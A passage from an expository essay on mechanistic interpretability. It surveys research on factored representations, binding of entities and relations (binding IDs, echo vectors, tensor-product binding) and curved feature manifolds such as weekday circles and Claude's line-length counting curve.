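In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) trained transformers on data of this kind. They merged the five outputs at each step into a single token, one of 432, so the input was effectively a local code and did not reveal that there were five processes. In the trained network, 11 dimensions accounted for 95% of the variance in the activations, whereas a factored code would have needed 10 and a joint code 135. The network represented the processes in roughly perpendicular subspaces, and this separation was already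 present in the vectors it assigned to input tokens.

The main network had only 120 dimensions, too few for the joint code, but networks with 480 gave similar results. A lack of dimensions therefore cannot explain the factoring.

Shai and colleagues also replaced some tokens with random ones. This makes beliefs about the five processes depend on one another, because a genuine token gives information about all five, while a random one gives none. A factored code then loses information. Even so, the networks first compressed their activations to about 10 dimensions, and expanded them later if the noise was heavy. Shai and colleagues conclude that transformers have a built-in bias toward factoring. Alternatively, the networks may learn the separate processes first because these account for most of the achievable improvement.

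The processes need not be independent. Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026), in *Beliefs in feedback*, trained transformers on the behaviour of $N$ simulated agents that respond to one another's actions. A joint belief state would have $9^N - 1$ dimensions and a factored one $8N$. For five agents, that is 59,048 dimensions compared with 40. Some of these dimensions vary little, so fewer are needed to account for 95% of the variance. A joint code would need 19, 52 and 124 dimensions for three, four and five agents, between 2.5 and 11 times as many as a factored code. The trained networks matched the factored code to within one dimension.

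In an experiment with two agents, Ehrlich and colleagues also replaced the network's belief about one agent with a belief taken from a different sequence. The predictions moved about 98% of the way to what they should be under the new belief, so the network does use the separate parts. (They report that this did not work for every kind of process.)

Factoring became less effective when Ehrlich and colleagues hid one agent's actions. The best possible belief state grew from 8 dimensions to about 22, because uncertainty about the hidden actions linked the two agents. The trained networks also used more dimensions, 27 on average instead of 16. Text leaves out much about the people and events that produced it, so this situation may be common for language models.

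Ehrlich and colleagues acknowledge that a dimension count based on variance cannot detect features stored in superposition. Their networks and those of Shai and colleagues had few factors to store. A layer with 1,000 dimensions has room for 500 two-dimensional factors at right angles. If a language model must store more than that, its factors will have to overlap too.

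## How can a sum of features say what belongs to what?

Whether a network stores factors or combinations, it sometimes has to record how things are related. Wattenberg and Viégas (2024), in *Relational Composition in Neural Networks*, give the example of a duck perched on a capybara. If a network has one direction for each animal and simply adds them, a capybara perched on a duck produces the same vector:

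$$v_{\text{duck}} + v_{\text{capybara}} = v_{\text{capybara}} + v_{\text{duck}}.$$

This is an instance of the binding problem, the problem of recording which property or role belongs to which object. Even if the two directions were at right angles in a space with plenty of room, you still couldn't tell from their sum which animal is on top, so the problem isn't caused by overlap. The objection is to superposition's assumption that contributions simply add up.

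A separate feature for every whole scene would avoid the problem, but 1,000 animals would require 999,000 such features for the relation "on" alone.

### Roles and fillers

Fodor and Pylyshyn's *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988) made a similar point against connectionism, which models the mind as a network of simple units. Classical theories treat thoughts as structures built from symbols, somewhat like sentences, and Fodor and Pylyshyn claimed that connectionist theories have no such structures. *Connectionist Languages of Thought* quotes their requirement that the content of a complex representation depend on the contents of its parts "together with its constituent structure". "Mary loves John" and "John loves Mary" have the same parts, so only the structure can distinguish them. Anyone who can think one thought can also think the other, which would be a coincidence if each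 had its own unit.

Smolensky gave an influential reply in *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures* (1990). He assigned vectors to roles, such as "on top", as well as to the things that fill them. He bound a filler to a role by multiplying every entry of one vector by every entry of the other, which produces a table of numbers (their outer product). He then added up the tables for all the pairs.

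For example, let the duck be $d = (1, 2)$ and the capybara $c = (3, 1)$, and let the roles be $t = (1, 1)$ for the top and $b = (1, -1)$ for the bottom. The two scenes are

$$d\,t^\top + c\,b^\top = \begin{pmatrix} 4 & -2 \\ 3 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad c\,t^\top + d\,b^\top = \begin{pmatrix} 4 & 2 \\ 3 & -1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

To find which animal is on top in the first scene, we multiply its table by $t$. The result is $(2, 4)$, the duck's vector doubled. Multiplying by $b$ gives $(6, 2)$, the capybara's vector doubled. The factor of two is the squared length of the role vectors. The method is exact here because the role vectors are at right angles.

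A sum can record structure if each item is bound to its role before it is added. But binding a filler with 1,000 entries to a role with 1,000 entries by tensor product takes a million numbers, so later designs compress the result and accept some error. Wattenberg and Viégas report mixed evidence that trained networks do something similar. A study of CLIP, a model that matches images with captions, had largely negative results, while another study found signs of tensor products in recurrent networks.

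### Matrix binding and echo vectors

Another way to preserve order fits more easily into a network's activation vectors. Choose two different matrices $A$ and $B$, and represent the ordered pair $(x, y)$ by

$$r = Ax + By.$$

If $x$ is the animal on top and $y$ the one underneath, swapping the animals generally changes $r$. To check whether the duck is on top, one takes the inner product of $r$ with $Av_{\text{duck}}$. To check whether it is underneath, one uses $Bv_{\text{duck}}$ instead. If $A$ and $B$ are random orthogonal matrices, which preserve lengths and angles, then the readouts for a duck on a capybara are

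$$\langle r, Av_{\text{duck}}\rangle = 1 + \langle Bv_{\text{capybara}}, Av_{\text{duck}}\rangle \approx 1,$$

$$\langle r, Bv_{\text{duck}}\rangle = \langle Av_{\text{duck}}, Bv_{\text{duck}}\rangle + \langle v_{\text{capybara}}, v_{\text{duck}}\rangle \approx 0.$$

In 1,000 dimensions, each error term is typically about 0.03 in size, provided the two animals' own directions are also nearly perpendicular. The errors accumulate as the number of roles grows.

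Wattenberg and Viégas point out that a transformer's attention layers do something similar, because they multiply information by a matrix when they copy it from one token to another. The match is inexact, partly because these matrices can carry over only some of the dimensions.

Matrix binding would complicate the search for features. Suppose a network has $m$ concepts and stores pairs as $x + Ay$. Its activation vectors are sparse sums of $2m$ directions, $v_1, \dots, v_m$ and $Av_1, \dots, Av_m$. An SAE that works perfectly will return all $2m$ directions, with nothing to indicate that $v_{\text{duck}}$ and $Av_{\text{duck}}$ both concern ducks. Wattenberg and Viégas call such duplicates echo vectors. If the network stored lists of three items in the same way, each concept would have three vectors.

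Echoes also affect whether a layer counts as being in superposition. A layer with 1,000 dimensions can hold 600 concepts at right angles, but not the 1,200 directions needed to use each concept in two roles. A layer that uses them all in both roles is in superposition only if "duck" counts as two features, one for each role. Researchers could look for echoes by checking whether a single matrix maps many of an SAE's atoms onto other atoms.

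### Predicting behaviour and steering it

Wattenberg and Viégas use a hypothetical example to show how echoes could mislead someone who wants to make a model less toxic. Suppose a layer does nothing except add information about the previous token to each token's vector:

$$t_i' = t_i + A\,t_{i-1}.$$

If $v$ is the direction for toxic content before this layer, then after the layer, $v$ means that the current word is toxic and $Av$ means that the previous word was. Suppose a researcher trains a probe only on the last token of each prompt, which is always a harmless word such as "the". The component along $v$ never varies there, so the probe learns $Av$. The probe may predict toxic output very well.

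The researcher might then try to remove toxicity by subtracting $Av$ from every token. But the later layers may care more about the current word than the previous one. Suppose they score the tendency towards a toxic next word as

$$0.9\,\langle x, v\rangle + 0.2\,\langle x, Av\rangle,$$

with weights invented for illustration and $v$ and $Av$ at right angles. Moving the activation vector one unit against $Av$ lowers the score by only 0.2. A probe trained on all tokens might have found $v + Av$, and one unit against that direction lowers the score by 0.78. The best direction is $0.9v + 0.2Av$, which lowers it by 0.92. Wattenberg and Viégas call this mismatch a predict/control discrepancy.

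Several research groups have reported that the best vector for predicting a behaviour differs from the best one for steering it. This is only weak evidence for echoes, because a probe can also pick up correlations that the network never uses. In any case, Yao and colleagues showed that directions and probes are different kinds of object.

*Slot Machines* (Bogdan and Lindsey, 2026) provides better evidence. Bogdan and Lindsey gave the language model Qwen3-32B 10,000 prompts, each of which described eight characters in turn and implied one of 15 traits for each. They then trained a probe that could learn several sets of weights for the same traits. One set detected the current character's trait, and another detected the previous character's. The two sets were almost uncorrelated (correlation 0.11), so "this character is brave" and "the previous character was brave" have different directions,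 as echo vectors would.

The echoes are not rotations of the originals. A rotation would preserve the similarities between traits, but these correlated at only 0.34 across the two sets. A matrix that stretches some directions more than others could still relate the two sets, so the low correlation does not rule out matrix binding.

Bogdan and Lindsey also found that the copy the model uses depends on the question. In a list such as "Alice is tall. Bob is cool", a probe can read Alice's trait from Bob's tokens as well as from her own. When they replaced the activations at Bob's tokens with those from a prompt that gave Alice a different trait, the model's answer to whether anyone in the list was tall hardly changed. Replacing the activations at Alice's tokens did change it. The copy at Bob's tokens mattered when the question was who came after Alice, or whether two neighbouring characters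 had opposite traits.

### What a search for meaningful directions would miss

An echo vector has a meaning, but the usual way of labelling atoms could easily get it wrong. For example, an atom for "the previous character was tall" is active on text about Bob, who may be short. Other kinds of relational information may not appear as meaningful directions at all.

Some relations may exist only between tokens. In BERT, an older language model, a fixed matrix $M$ relates the activation vectors of two words to their distance in the sentence's grammatical tree:

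$$\lVert Mt_i - Mt_j \rVert^2 \approx \text{distance between words } i \text{ and } j.$$

In "the duck sleeps", "duck" is one step from "sleeps" and "the" is two. Recovering these distances requires comparing the words' vectors, but an ordinary SAE processes one activation vector at a time. Wattenberg and Viégas suggest training dictionaries on the differences between tokens instead.

Other directions may be too rare for an SAE to find. If a network compresses Smolensky's tables into its activation vectors, $m$ concepts can produce up to $m^2$ directions, or 100 million for 10,000 concepts. "Inspiring" and "architecture" may each be common enough for an SAE to learn, while their combination is not. Wattenberg and Viégas use the term "dark matter" for representations that SAEs miss in this way.

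A failed probe doesn't show that binding is absent either. Some studies concluded that models like CLIP treat a caption as an unordered bag of words, but *Formalizing the Binding Problem* (2026) objects that these studies relied mainly on linear probes. The number of possible bindings grows combinatorially, and separating them linearly may require exponentially many dimensions.

A network can also bind things by reference. Databases often link two records by giving both the same identifier, which has no meaning of its own. If a network does this, the identifier doesn't have to correspond to anything in the text, and its vector could vary almost randomly from one text to the next, as long as different identifiers remain distinguishable.

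### Binding IDs in language models

Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How Do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, found evidence of such identifiers. Their main task used short texts stating that Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob lives in the capital of Thailand, then asked which city one of them lives in. They proposed that the model attaches one abstract binding ID to "Alice" and "France" and another to "Bob" and "Thailand", and answers a question about Bob by retrieving the country with Bob's ID.

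They first replaced the activations at "France" with those of the first country in another text. When asked about Alice, the model favoured the new country's capital, so those activations contained whatever linked a country to Alice. They also altered the model's position information so that the two names appeared to have swapped places. The answers barely changed, which suggests that the link is not simply a token's location.

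If binding IDs are vectors that the model adds, the activations for country $a$ in pair $k$ should be

$$f(a) + b(k),$$

where $f(a)$ depends only on the country and $b(k)$ only on the pair. Feng and Steinhardt could not measure $b(0)$ and $b(1)$ separately, but they estimated the difference between them by averaging over 500 samples. Adding this difference to the first country and subtracting it from the second should exchange their IDs. They did the same for the names. The table gives the accuracy of LLaMA-30B, an early open model from Meta, measured against the original text.

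| Intervention | Question about the first person | Question about the second person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 100% |
| Exchange the countries' IDs | 0% | 3% |
| Exchange the names' IDs | 0% | 1% |
| Exchange both | 97% | 99% |

Swapping one set of IDs made the model give the other person's city, and swapping both restored the original answers. Random vectors of the same length had almost no effect. These results are strong evidence that the model adds a vector to mark each pair and uses that vector to answer.

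ID vectors estimated on one task also worked on another. In a version with three people, vectors estimated from a task about coloured shapes gave 71% accuracy, compared with 88% for vectors from the original task and 33% for guessing. Mixtures of ID vectors also worked as IDs, and the model confused two IDs only when they were close together, so the IDs do not form a fixed set of separate directions. Feng and Steinhardt found a question-answering task on which the model used a different mechanism.

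### How models retrieve what they have bound

Later researchers found that the IDs largely track order. *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes a common finding that models mark an entity as first, second or third, whatever it is, and use this to find the matching attribute. This is compatible with Feng and Steinhardt's result about position, because they moved the names only after the model had numbered them.

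Most of this evidence came from short lists. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, tested lists of 20 groups and found that order was not enough. They used pairs of prompts like these:

- *First prompt:* Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, Tim loves tea. What does Tim love?
- *Second prompt:* Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam, Tim loves tea. What does Ann love?

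They took the activation vector at the last token of the second prompt and inserted it at the same place in the first. The model's answer then depends on what that vector contains.

| Mechanism | What the vector contains | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Positional | "the second pair" | jam |
| Lexical | "the pair with Ann in it" | ale |
| Reflexive | a pointer to "pie" | pie |
| None of these | nothing that affects the answer | tea |

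Nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters used all three mechanisms. The positional mechanism dominated at the beginning and end of a list. For groups in the middle, it accounted for only about 20% of Gemma 2 2B's answers, and many of the remaining answers came from neighbouring groups.

The choice between the other two mechanisms depends on word order, because attention can only use the current and earlier words. When the model reaches "tea" in "Tim loves tea", it can copy "Tim" into that position, so it can later answer a question about Tim by searching for his name and finding "tea". "Tim" comes too early to contain "tea", so the model needs a pointer to Tim instead to answer "Who loves tea?"

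Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested whether the pointer was just the answer itself by replacing "pie" in the second prompt with "cod", which does not occur in the first. The model did not answer "cod" when they inserted the vector from just before retrieval, but it did when they used the next layer's vector. The earlier vector therefore contained a reference that had nothing to refer to in the first prompt.

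A simple formula combining the three mechanisms matched the model's predictions with an average similarity of 0.95 on a scale from 0 to 1. A purely positional account scored 0.44, below the 0.50 scored by treating every group as equally likely. Earlier tests had used only two or three pairs, too few to reveal how incomplete the positional account was.

When each entity has several attributes, the model also has to distinguish the relations. In *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models*, Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2026) studied texts in which each person was born in one city and now lives in another. They could predict which person and relation a city belonged to from its activation vector in Llama 3 8B and Qwen3-8B, using only two to five dimensions. The cities formed a rough grid, with people along one axis and relations along the other.

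Moving a city's vector out of its cell made the model less likely to give that city as the answer. Moving the vectors in random directions had little effect, so the models do use the grid. The texts were synthetic, though, and in real documents the grid appeared only when the text resembled the training examples.

### What token positions contribute

In all these experiments, the model can keep each pair at its own tokens and use attention to find the right one. Bogdan and Lindsey tested what happens when this is difficult, with sentences such as "Alice prepares and Bob consumes food. Bob prepares and Alice consumes drinks." The first token at which the model can record both facts about the food is "food". If it just added directions for Alice, Bob, preparing and consuming there, it would get the same vector as if Bob prepared the food and Alice consumed it, which is the same problem as in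 the duck and capybara example.

Qwen3-32B did barely better than chance at identifying who prepared or consumed what, and much larger open models often failed too. Most models were almost perfect when each fact had its own sentence. They also did much better with "Food is prepared by Alice and consumed by Bob", which lets them store one fact at each name. These comparisons strongly suggest that the models normally avoid the binding problem by spreading the facts over several tokens.

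Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro mostly succeeded, so the limit is not absolute, but nobody knows how they did it. They might use a direction for each combination, keep the two facts in separate slots, or store one of them at the full stop's token position.

### Are bound features still directions that add?

A defender of superposition can reply that bound features are still directions that add. In Feng and Steinhardt's experiments, a country's activations behave like a country vector plus an ID vector. In matrix binding, "duck on top" has the direction $Av_{\text{duck}}$ and "duck underneath" has $Bv_{\text{duck}}$. Even Smolensky's table is a sum of vectors if its entries are written in a single row. Dai and colleagues say their grid extends the linear representation hypothesis.

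This reply keeps the claim that contributions add up, which the experiments on exchanging IDs directly support. Binding may even make superposition more likely, because every new role or slot can require another direction for each concept. But the reply gives up the idea that "duck" has one fixed direction, unless "duck on top" and "duck underneath" count as separate features. A list of features that separates them leaves out the matrix that connects them.

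Binding IDs create a bigger problem for anyone who hopes to describe a network by listing its features. A list for the whole passage about Alice and Bob would contain Alice, Bob, France, Thailand and the two IDs. If Alice and Bob exchanged countries, the list would be the same.

Listing the features token by token helps, because "Alice" and "France" would both have the first ID. But a reader can learn from the list where Alice lives only if they already know that the model matches IDs. The match may not be visible in the vectors, since Feng and Steinhardt allow a name's ID vector to differ from its country's. The matching rule is tacit knowledge of the kind Smith described, because it is in the weights that compare tokens and no feature has to represent it.

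## What if concepts are curves and surfaces?

The binding experiments tested how a network attaches one thing to another, but each thing was either present or absent. Many concepts take a range of values instead. The day of the week, for example, has seven possible values, which form a cycle. Arranging them in order along a single direction would put Monday and Sunday at opposite ends, even though they are adjacent, so a network might place them on a circle.

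A circle is a simple example of a feature manifold, a curve or surface in activation space along which the network lays out a concept's values. If $u$ and $w$ are perpendicular directions of length one, the points of the circle are

$$f(\theta) = r\,(\cos\theta \; u + \sin\theta \; w).$$

The angle $\theta$ gives the day, and the radius $r$ can represent how strongly the concept is present. At a fixed radius, the circle has an intrinsic dimension of one because a single number locates any point on it, but it spans two dimensions of the space.

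### When does a feature need more than one dimension?

Two ordinary features also fill a plane, so finding points spread over a plane proves little. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, proposed a way to tell the cases apart. They treat a feature $f$ as a function that assigns a vector to every input on which it is active. The feature is *reducible* if some rotation and shift splits its coordinates into two parts, $a$ and $b$, that meet either of these conditions:

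- *Separable:* $p(a,b) = p(a)\,p(b)$. The two parts are statistically independent, as Engels and colleagues suppose latitude and longitude to be.
- *Mixture:* $p(a,b) = w\,p_1(a)\,\delta(b) + (1-w)\,p_2(a,b)$, where $w$ is between 0 and 1 and the two terms never overlap. The symbol $\delta(b)$ puts all the probability at $b = 0$, so on a share $w$ of the inputs the feature needs only the dimensions of $a$. Breeds of dog with one direction each are an example.

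If no rotation and shift achieves either, the feature is irreducible. Real activations rarely meet such conditions exactly, so Engels and colleagues measure how close they come:

$$S(f) = \min I(a;b), \qquad M_\epsilon(f) = \max_{v,\,c}\; P\left(|v \cdot f + c| < \epsilon\sqrt{\mathbb{E}[(v \cdot f + c)^2]}\right).$$

The separability index $S$ is the smallest mutual information between the two parts (how much knowing one helps predict the other) across all rotations. In two dimensions, the mixture index $M_\epsilon$ is the largest share of points that fits into a narrow band around a line. An irreducible feature should have a high $S$ and a low $M_\epsilon$.

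A circle does well on both tests. However it is rotated, a point's horizontal coordinate leaves at most two possible values for its vertical coordinate. With $\epsilon = 0.1$, the value Engels and colleagues used, no band contains more than about 22% of points spread evenly around the circle. By contrast, if two features are equally common and never active together, their points form a cross, and one band contains at least half of them.

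### Circles for weekdays and months

Engels and colleagues looked for candidates by grouping SAE atoms that point in similar directions. They rebuilt the activation vectors from one group at a time and applied the two tests to the result. In GPT-2, the groups for weekdays, months, and years of the twentieth century ranked 9th, 28th, and 15th out of 1,000. The values in each group lay in order around a circle. The researchers had already spotted these three groups by eye, and they could not explain why so few others were interpretable. The open model Mistral 7B also had circles for weekdays and months.

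A network might represent something as a circle without ever using the circle, so Engels and colleagues gave three models prompts such as "Two days from Monday is" and "Four months from January is".

| Model | Weekday problems solved | Month problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 29 of 49 | 143 of 144 |
| Mistral 7B | 31 of 49 | 125 of 144 |
| GPT-2 | 8 of 49 | 10 of 144 |
| Guessing among the possible answers | 7 of 49 | 12 of 144 |

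GPT-2 has the circles but does no better than guessing. In the other two models, the researchers tested the circle by intervening on it. They fitted a linear map from the activation vector at the word "Monday" to the point $(\cos 2\pi\alpha/7,\ \sin 2\pi\alpha/7)$, where $\alpha$ is the number of the day. They then moved that point to another day's position and set everything else in the vector to its average.

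In early layers, this had almost as much effect as replacing the whole vector with one from a prompt about the other day. At layer 8 of Mistral, the model's score for the original answer fell to 2.58 below its score for the new one, averaged over all the weekday problems. With the plane that the SAE had found, the gap was 2.01. The SAE's plane also worked at layer 6, with a gap of 2.32, but the fitted plane had no useful effect at that layer.

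So two numbers are enough to set the day these models count from. Engels and colleagues also tried points inside and outside the circle, and Mistral's answer depended mainly on the angle. They also found that "very early on Monday" landed closer to Sunday than "very late on Monday" did, which is harder to explain if the network only stores seven separate days.

### From planes to manifolds

Engels and colleagues revised the superposition hypothesis to allow for such features. In their version, an activation vector is

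$$x = \sum_i V_i f_i,$$

where each $f_i$ is an irreducible feature with a few dimensions and the matrix $V_i$ places it in activation space. There are still many more features than dimensions, and few are active at once. Different features must occupy nearly perpendicular subspaces, so that every direction in one has an inner product of at most $\delta$ with every direction in another.

Wider features leave less room. The number that Engels and colleagues can guarantee to fit grows roughly as $e^{C\delta^2 d/k^2}$, where $k$ is the largest number of dimensions any feature needs and $C$ is a constant. Doubling $k$ therefore means quadrupling the width of the layer to keep about the same guarantee. (The true capacity may be much higher, since their upper bound is far above this.)

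The formula says which subspace a feature occupies but not what shape it makes there. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, include the shape:

$$x = \sum_{i \in S} f_i(m_i), \qquad m_i \in \mathcal{M}_i.$$

Here $S$ is the small set of concepts present on this input, $\mathcal{M}_i$ is the manifold of values that concept $i$ can take, $m_i$ is its current value, and $f_i$ maps that value to a vector. If $\mathcal{M}_i$ is a ray, a value is a strength $a_i \geq 0$ and $f_i(a_i) = a_i v_i$. When every manifold is a ray, the sum becomes $\sum_i a_i v_i$, which is the original hypothesis. If $\mathcal{M}_i$ is the weekday circle, its term is the formula for $f(\theta)$ above.

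Bhalla and colleagues require the manifolds to have far fewer dimensions than the layer, because otherwise the formula would fit every network. They use the formula to study what an SAE does to curved data, and do not claim that real networks satisfy it. Goodfire's *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?* explains that an SAE often covers a curve with partly overlapping atoms.

### Why bend a straight line?

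Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025), in *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, found that GPT-2's activation vectors for the years 1900 to 1999 lie on a curve that winds through several dimensions, although one direction might seem enough for a sequence that doesn't repeat. The years follow the curve in almost perfect order, with a rank correlation above 0.99. Even the circles for weekdays and months, which do repeat, bend out of their planes into a third dimension.

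Modell and colleagues asked when distance along such a curve matches distance in meaning. They make two assumptions. The first is that values and representations correspond one to one and continuously, so that nearby years have nearby vectors. The second is that for values close together, the cosine similarity of their vectors depends only on how far apart they are, and falls as the distance $s$ grows:

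$$\cos = g(s^2), \qquad g'(0) < 0.$$

The squared distance between two unit vectors is $2 - 2\cos\theta$, where $\theta$ is the angle between them. Since $g(0) = 1$, this is about $-2g'(0)\,s^2$ for small $s$. A small step of size $s$ in meaning therefore has length $\sqrt{-2g'(0)}\,s$ on the curve. Adding up the steps shows that the length of any path on the curve is $\sqrt{-2g'(0)}$ times the length of the matching path in meaning.

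Suppose that $g'(0) = -1/200$ when $s$ is in years. The constant is then 0.1, and the curve from 1900 to 1999 has length 9.9. But two vectors of length one are at most 2 apart, so the curve has to keep turning. Straight-line distance therefore works for neighbouring years but is a poor guide to how far apart two distant years are.

Curvature also lets a linear readout compute more functions of the value. A weighted sum of the coordinates of a simple arc can recover the value $z$. If the curve also has coordinates proportional to $z^2$ and $z^3$, a weighted sum can produce any cubic function of $z$, including one that peaks at a chosen year. A network could therefore benefit from bending the curve, but the correlations for years only describe where the points lie, so they don't establish whether GPT-2 computes anything with the curve.

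### A model that computes with a curve

The best evidence that a model does so comes from *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025), a study at the AI company Anthropic. It examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's smaller models, determines where to break lines in text of a fixed width. The model has to track the number of characters in the current line, compare it with the width of earlier lines, and work out whether the next word will fit. It has to do this from tokens, which are not labelled with their lengths.

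Gurnee and colleagues found that the model's average activation vectors for character counts from 1 to 150 lie on a twisting curve, and that six dimensions account for 95% of their variance. Ten atoms of a sparse dictionary each respond to a range of counts, for example 35 to 55 or 45 to 65. A linear probe predicts the count almost perfectly, with an $R^2$ of 0.985, but this does not mean that the model represents the count as a single direction.

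Removing these six dimensions in one early layer hurt the model's predictions mainly where the next token was a line break. Gurnee and colleagues also took a prompt that stopped 42 characters into a line and replaced the part of the activation vectors inside the subspace with the average for other character counts. This alone changed whether the model broke the line. The experiments show that the model uses the subspace, but the results would have been much the same if the points in it had formed some other shape.

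The argument for the curve itself comes from the attention heads (the units that compare tokens and copy information between them). Suppose a head has to compare a count $c$ with a line width $k$. If each lay along a single direction, their inner product would be proportional to $ck$, which keeps growing with $c$ instead of peaking when the line is nearly full. If both lie on a circle, the inner product is $\cos(\theta_c - \theta_k)$, which is largest when $c = k$. Rotating one circle slightly moves the peak to just before the end of the line.

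Gurnee and colleagues found heads that do essentially this with the curves in Claude. The heads' weights twist one curve so that each count lines up with a slightly larger width. Several heads use different offsets, because a single head can fail to distinguish, say, 5 remaining characters from 17.

The circle also helps explain why the model needs more than two dimensions. If 150 counts were spaced evenly around one circle, the inner product between two counts ten characters apart would be only about 9% lower than that of a count with itself. Bending the curve through more dimensions makes nearby counts easier to tell apart. Gurnee and colleagues showed that the model builds these bends from several attention heads in the first layer, each of which writes an almost straight line.

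These results are for one model, Claude, whose weights are not public. *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs*, a replication effort on open models, found that size alone does not determine how well a model breaks lines. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) compared ways of fine-tuning a model for the same task, and an idealised helix was a poor substitute for whatever the model learns by itself. Training the model directly on line breaks left an average error of 4.6 characters, compared with 7.3 when it was trained to match the helix and 7.9 when it was trained to match a plain count.

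### Steering along the curve

*Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues, 2026), from the interpretability company Goodfire, tested whether curves matter for steering. The researchers gave Llama 3.1 8B simple addition problems about weekdays, months, letters and ages. For each concept, they fitted one curve through the average activation vectors for the possible answers and another through the model's average output probabilities. The table shows how well distances between activation vectors correlate with distances along the output curve.

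| Concept | Measured along the activation curve | Measured in a straight line |
|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.99 | 0.89 |
| Months | 0.89 | 0.53 |
| Letters | 0.999 | 0.71 |
| Ages | 0.999 | 0.36 |

They then moved the activations from one answer to another in 50 steps. Along the curve from Monday to Thursday, the most likely answer changed to Tuesday, then Wednesday, then Thursday. Along a straight line, probability jumped between non-consecutive days, and near the middle an unrelated token was sometimes more likely than any day.

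This contrast is weaker evidence than it looks. The fitted curve runs through the averages for Tuesday and Wednesday, so steering along it inserts those averages in turn, and the model would presumably output those days in order even if nothing connected them. The straight path from Monday to Thursday would also skip the days between if every day had its own perpendicular direction.

The correlations are more informative, since seven perpendicular directions would put all the days at equal distances. The ordering probably reflects which words occur together in text. Wurgaft and colleagues also worked backwards, searching for interventions that would make the outputs follow their natural sequence. The activation vectors they found traced the activation curve. This is better evidence that the curve plays a causal role than the forward experiment, because the search targeted the model's behaviour.

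All these methods need a way to isolate one concept from everything else in the vector. Modell (2026), in *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition*, replaces the usual probe for a value $z$, such as a year, with one that also chooses which function of $z$ to predict:

$$\min_{f,\,w,\,b}\; \mathbb{E}\left[(f(z) - w^\top x - b)^2\right],$$

where $f$ must have mean zero and variance one. After finding the most predictable function, the probe looks for another that is uncorrelated with it, and so on. A second regression finds the direction $u_k$ that goes with each function $f_k$. The curve is then $u_1 f_1(z) + u_2 f_2(z) + \dots$

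Modell applied this to Llama 2 7B, using the titles of 29,503 songs, films and books. The most predictable function was close to the release year, which an ordinary probe would have found. Other functions roughly separated the decades. For 17,381 places in the United States, many functions picked out individual states, although the probe received only coordinates.

To test whether the model uses the curve for time, Modell added points from the curve to the activations at the end of a title and asked the model for the release date. Adding them in the first half of the network raised the probability of an answer within two years of the target. The effect varied considerably with the target year and had disappeared by layer 20. The model therefore uses something along this curve, but the experiment did not compare the curve with a straight line through the same years.

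### Does it help that planes still add?

Defenders of the superposition hypothesis can reply that a circle lies in a plane, and that vectors from different planes can still be added. Engels and colleagues agree, and call their features linear in the sense that each lies in a low-dimensional subspace. They object only to the claim that every such subspace is one-dimensional. Modell also considers manifolds compatible with superposition.

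I think this reply is right about everything except the literal wording of the original claim, but it makes features harder to catalogue. In the formula for the circle, $u$ and $w$ have no separate meanings, because any other perpendicular pair in the plane would work as well. A catalogue entry for weekdays therefore has to give the plane, the shape inside it and which point stands for which day.

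The reply also assumes that points on different manifolds are added together, but most of the experiments examined one concept at a time. The line-length study provides some evidence on this. Late in the network, the number of characters remaining on the line and the length of the next word are represented in nearly perpendicular subspaces. Gurnee and colleagues added the average vectors for the two quantities and found that a flat boundary separates the sums where the word fits from those where it does not. On real text, this boundary predicted line breaks with a score of 0.91, where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1.

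Magnitude codes are a harder counterexample. In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations* (2024), Csordás, Potts and colleagues trained networks to read a sequence one token at a time and then repeat it from a single activation vector. The smallest networks stored the token from each position at a different order of magnitude, rather than giving each position its own directions.

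For example, suppose token A is $(1, 0)$, token B is $(0, 1)$, and we shrink the second token in the sequence to a tenth of its size before adding it.

| Sequence | Activation vector |
|---|---|
| B, B | (0, 1.1) |
| B, A | (0.1, 1) |
| A, B | (1, 0.1) |
| A, A | (1.1, 0) |

The first token is easy to decode from the larger coordinate. But the four vectors lie on a straight line, and the second token alternates B, A, B, A along it, so no weighted sum with a threshold can separate the As from the Bs. A decoder has to identify the first token, subtract its contribution and decode the second from what remains.

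The contributions still add in this code, but not every feature has its own direction or plane, because "A in first place" and "A in second place" point in exactly the same direction. The code therefore contradicts even the revised hypothesis of Engels and colleagues, which requires nearly perpendicular subspaces.

Only the smallest networks used a magnitude code, and those are the networks where one would most expect overlapping directions. Larger networks learned linear representations. The result refutes the claim that all neural networks learn linear representations, but it doesn't show that language models use a magnitude code. Transformers have less need for one because they keep a separate vector for every token.

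### How many features does a circle hold?

The seven days of the week, represented in a plane, could be one two-dimensional feature or seven overlapping one-dimensional features. The second description resembles the pentagon in Elhage and colleagues' toy model, where five separate features shared two dimensions. The tests for irreducibility do not determine which description is correct. If a network gave the days seven perpendicular directions, they would count as a mixture, like the breeds of dog. But if the days are the corners of a heptagon in a plane, their mixture index is only 29%, not far from that of a circle.

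Evidence about use can help. The features in the pentagon were independent, so two could be active at once, and the points between their directions stood for combinations. The point between Monday and Tuesday seems to stand for a time between them, which favours a single variable. For the character count in Claude, though, there are at least four defensible numbers:

| What one counts | Number |
|---|---|
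| Variables | 1 |
| Dimensions that hold 95% of the variance | 6 |
| Atoms that respond to ranges of the count | 10 |
| Possible values up to 150 | 150 |

Ten atoms in six dimensions are in superposition by the usual definition, but a single variable represented by a curve in those dimensions is not. Gurnee and colleagues consider the atoms and the curve valid descriptions of the same thing, and identify the ripples in the curve with interference between the atoms. They find the curve simpler for understanding the computation.

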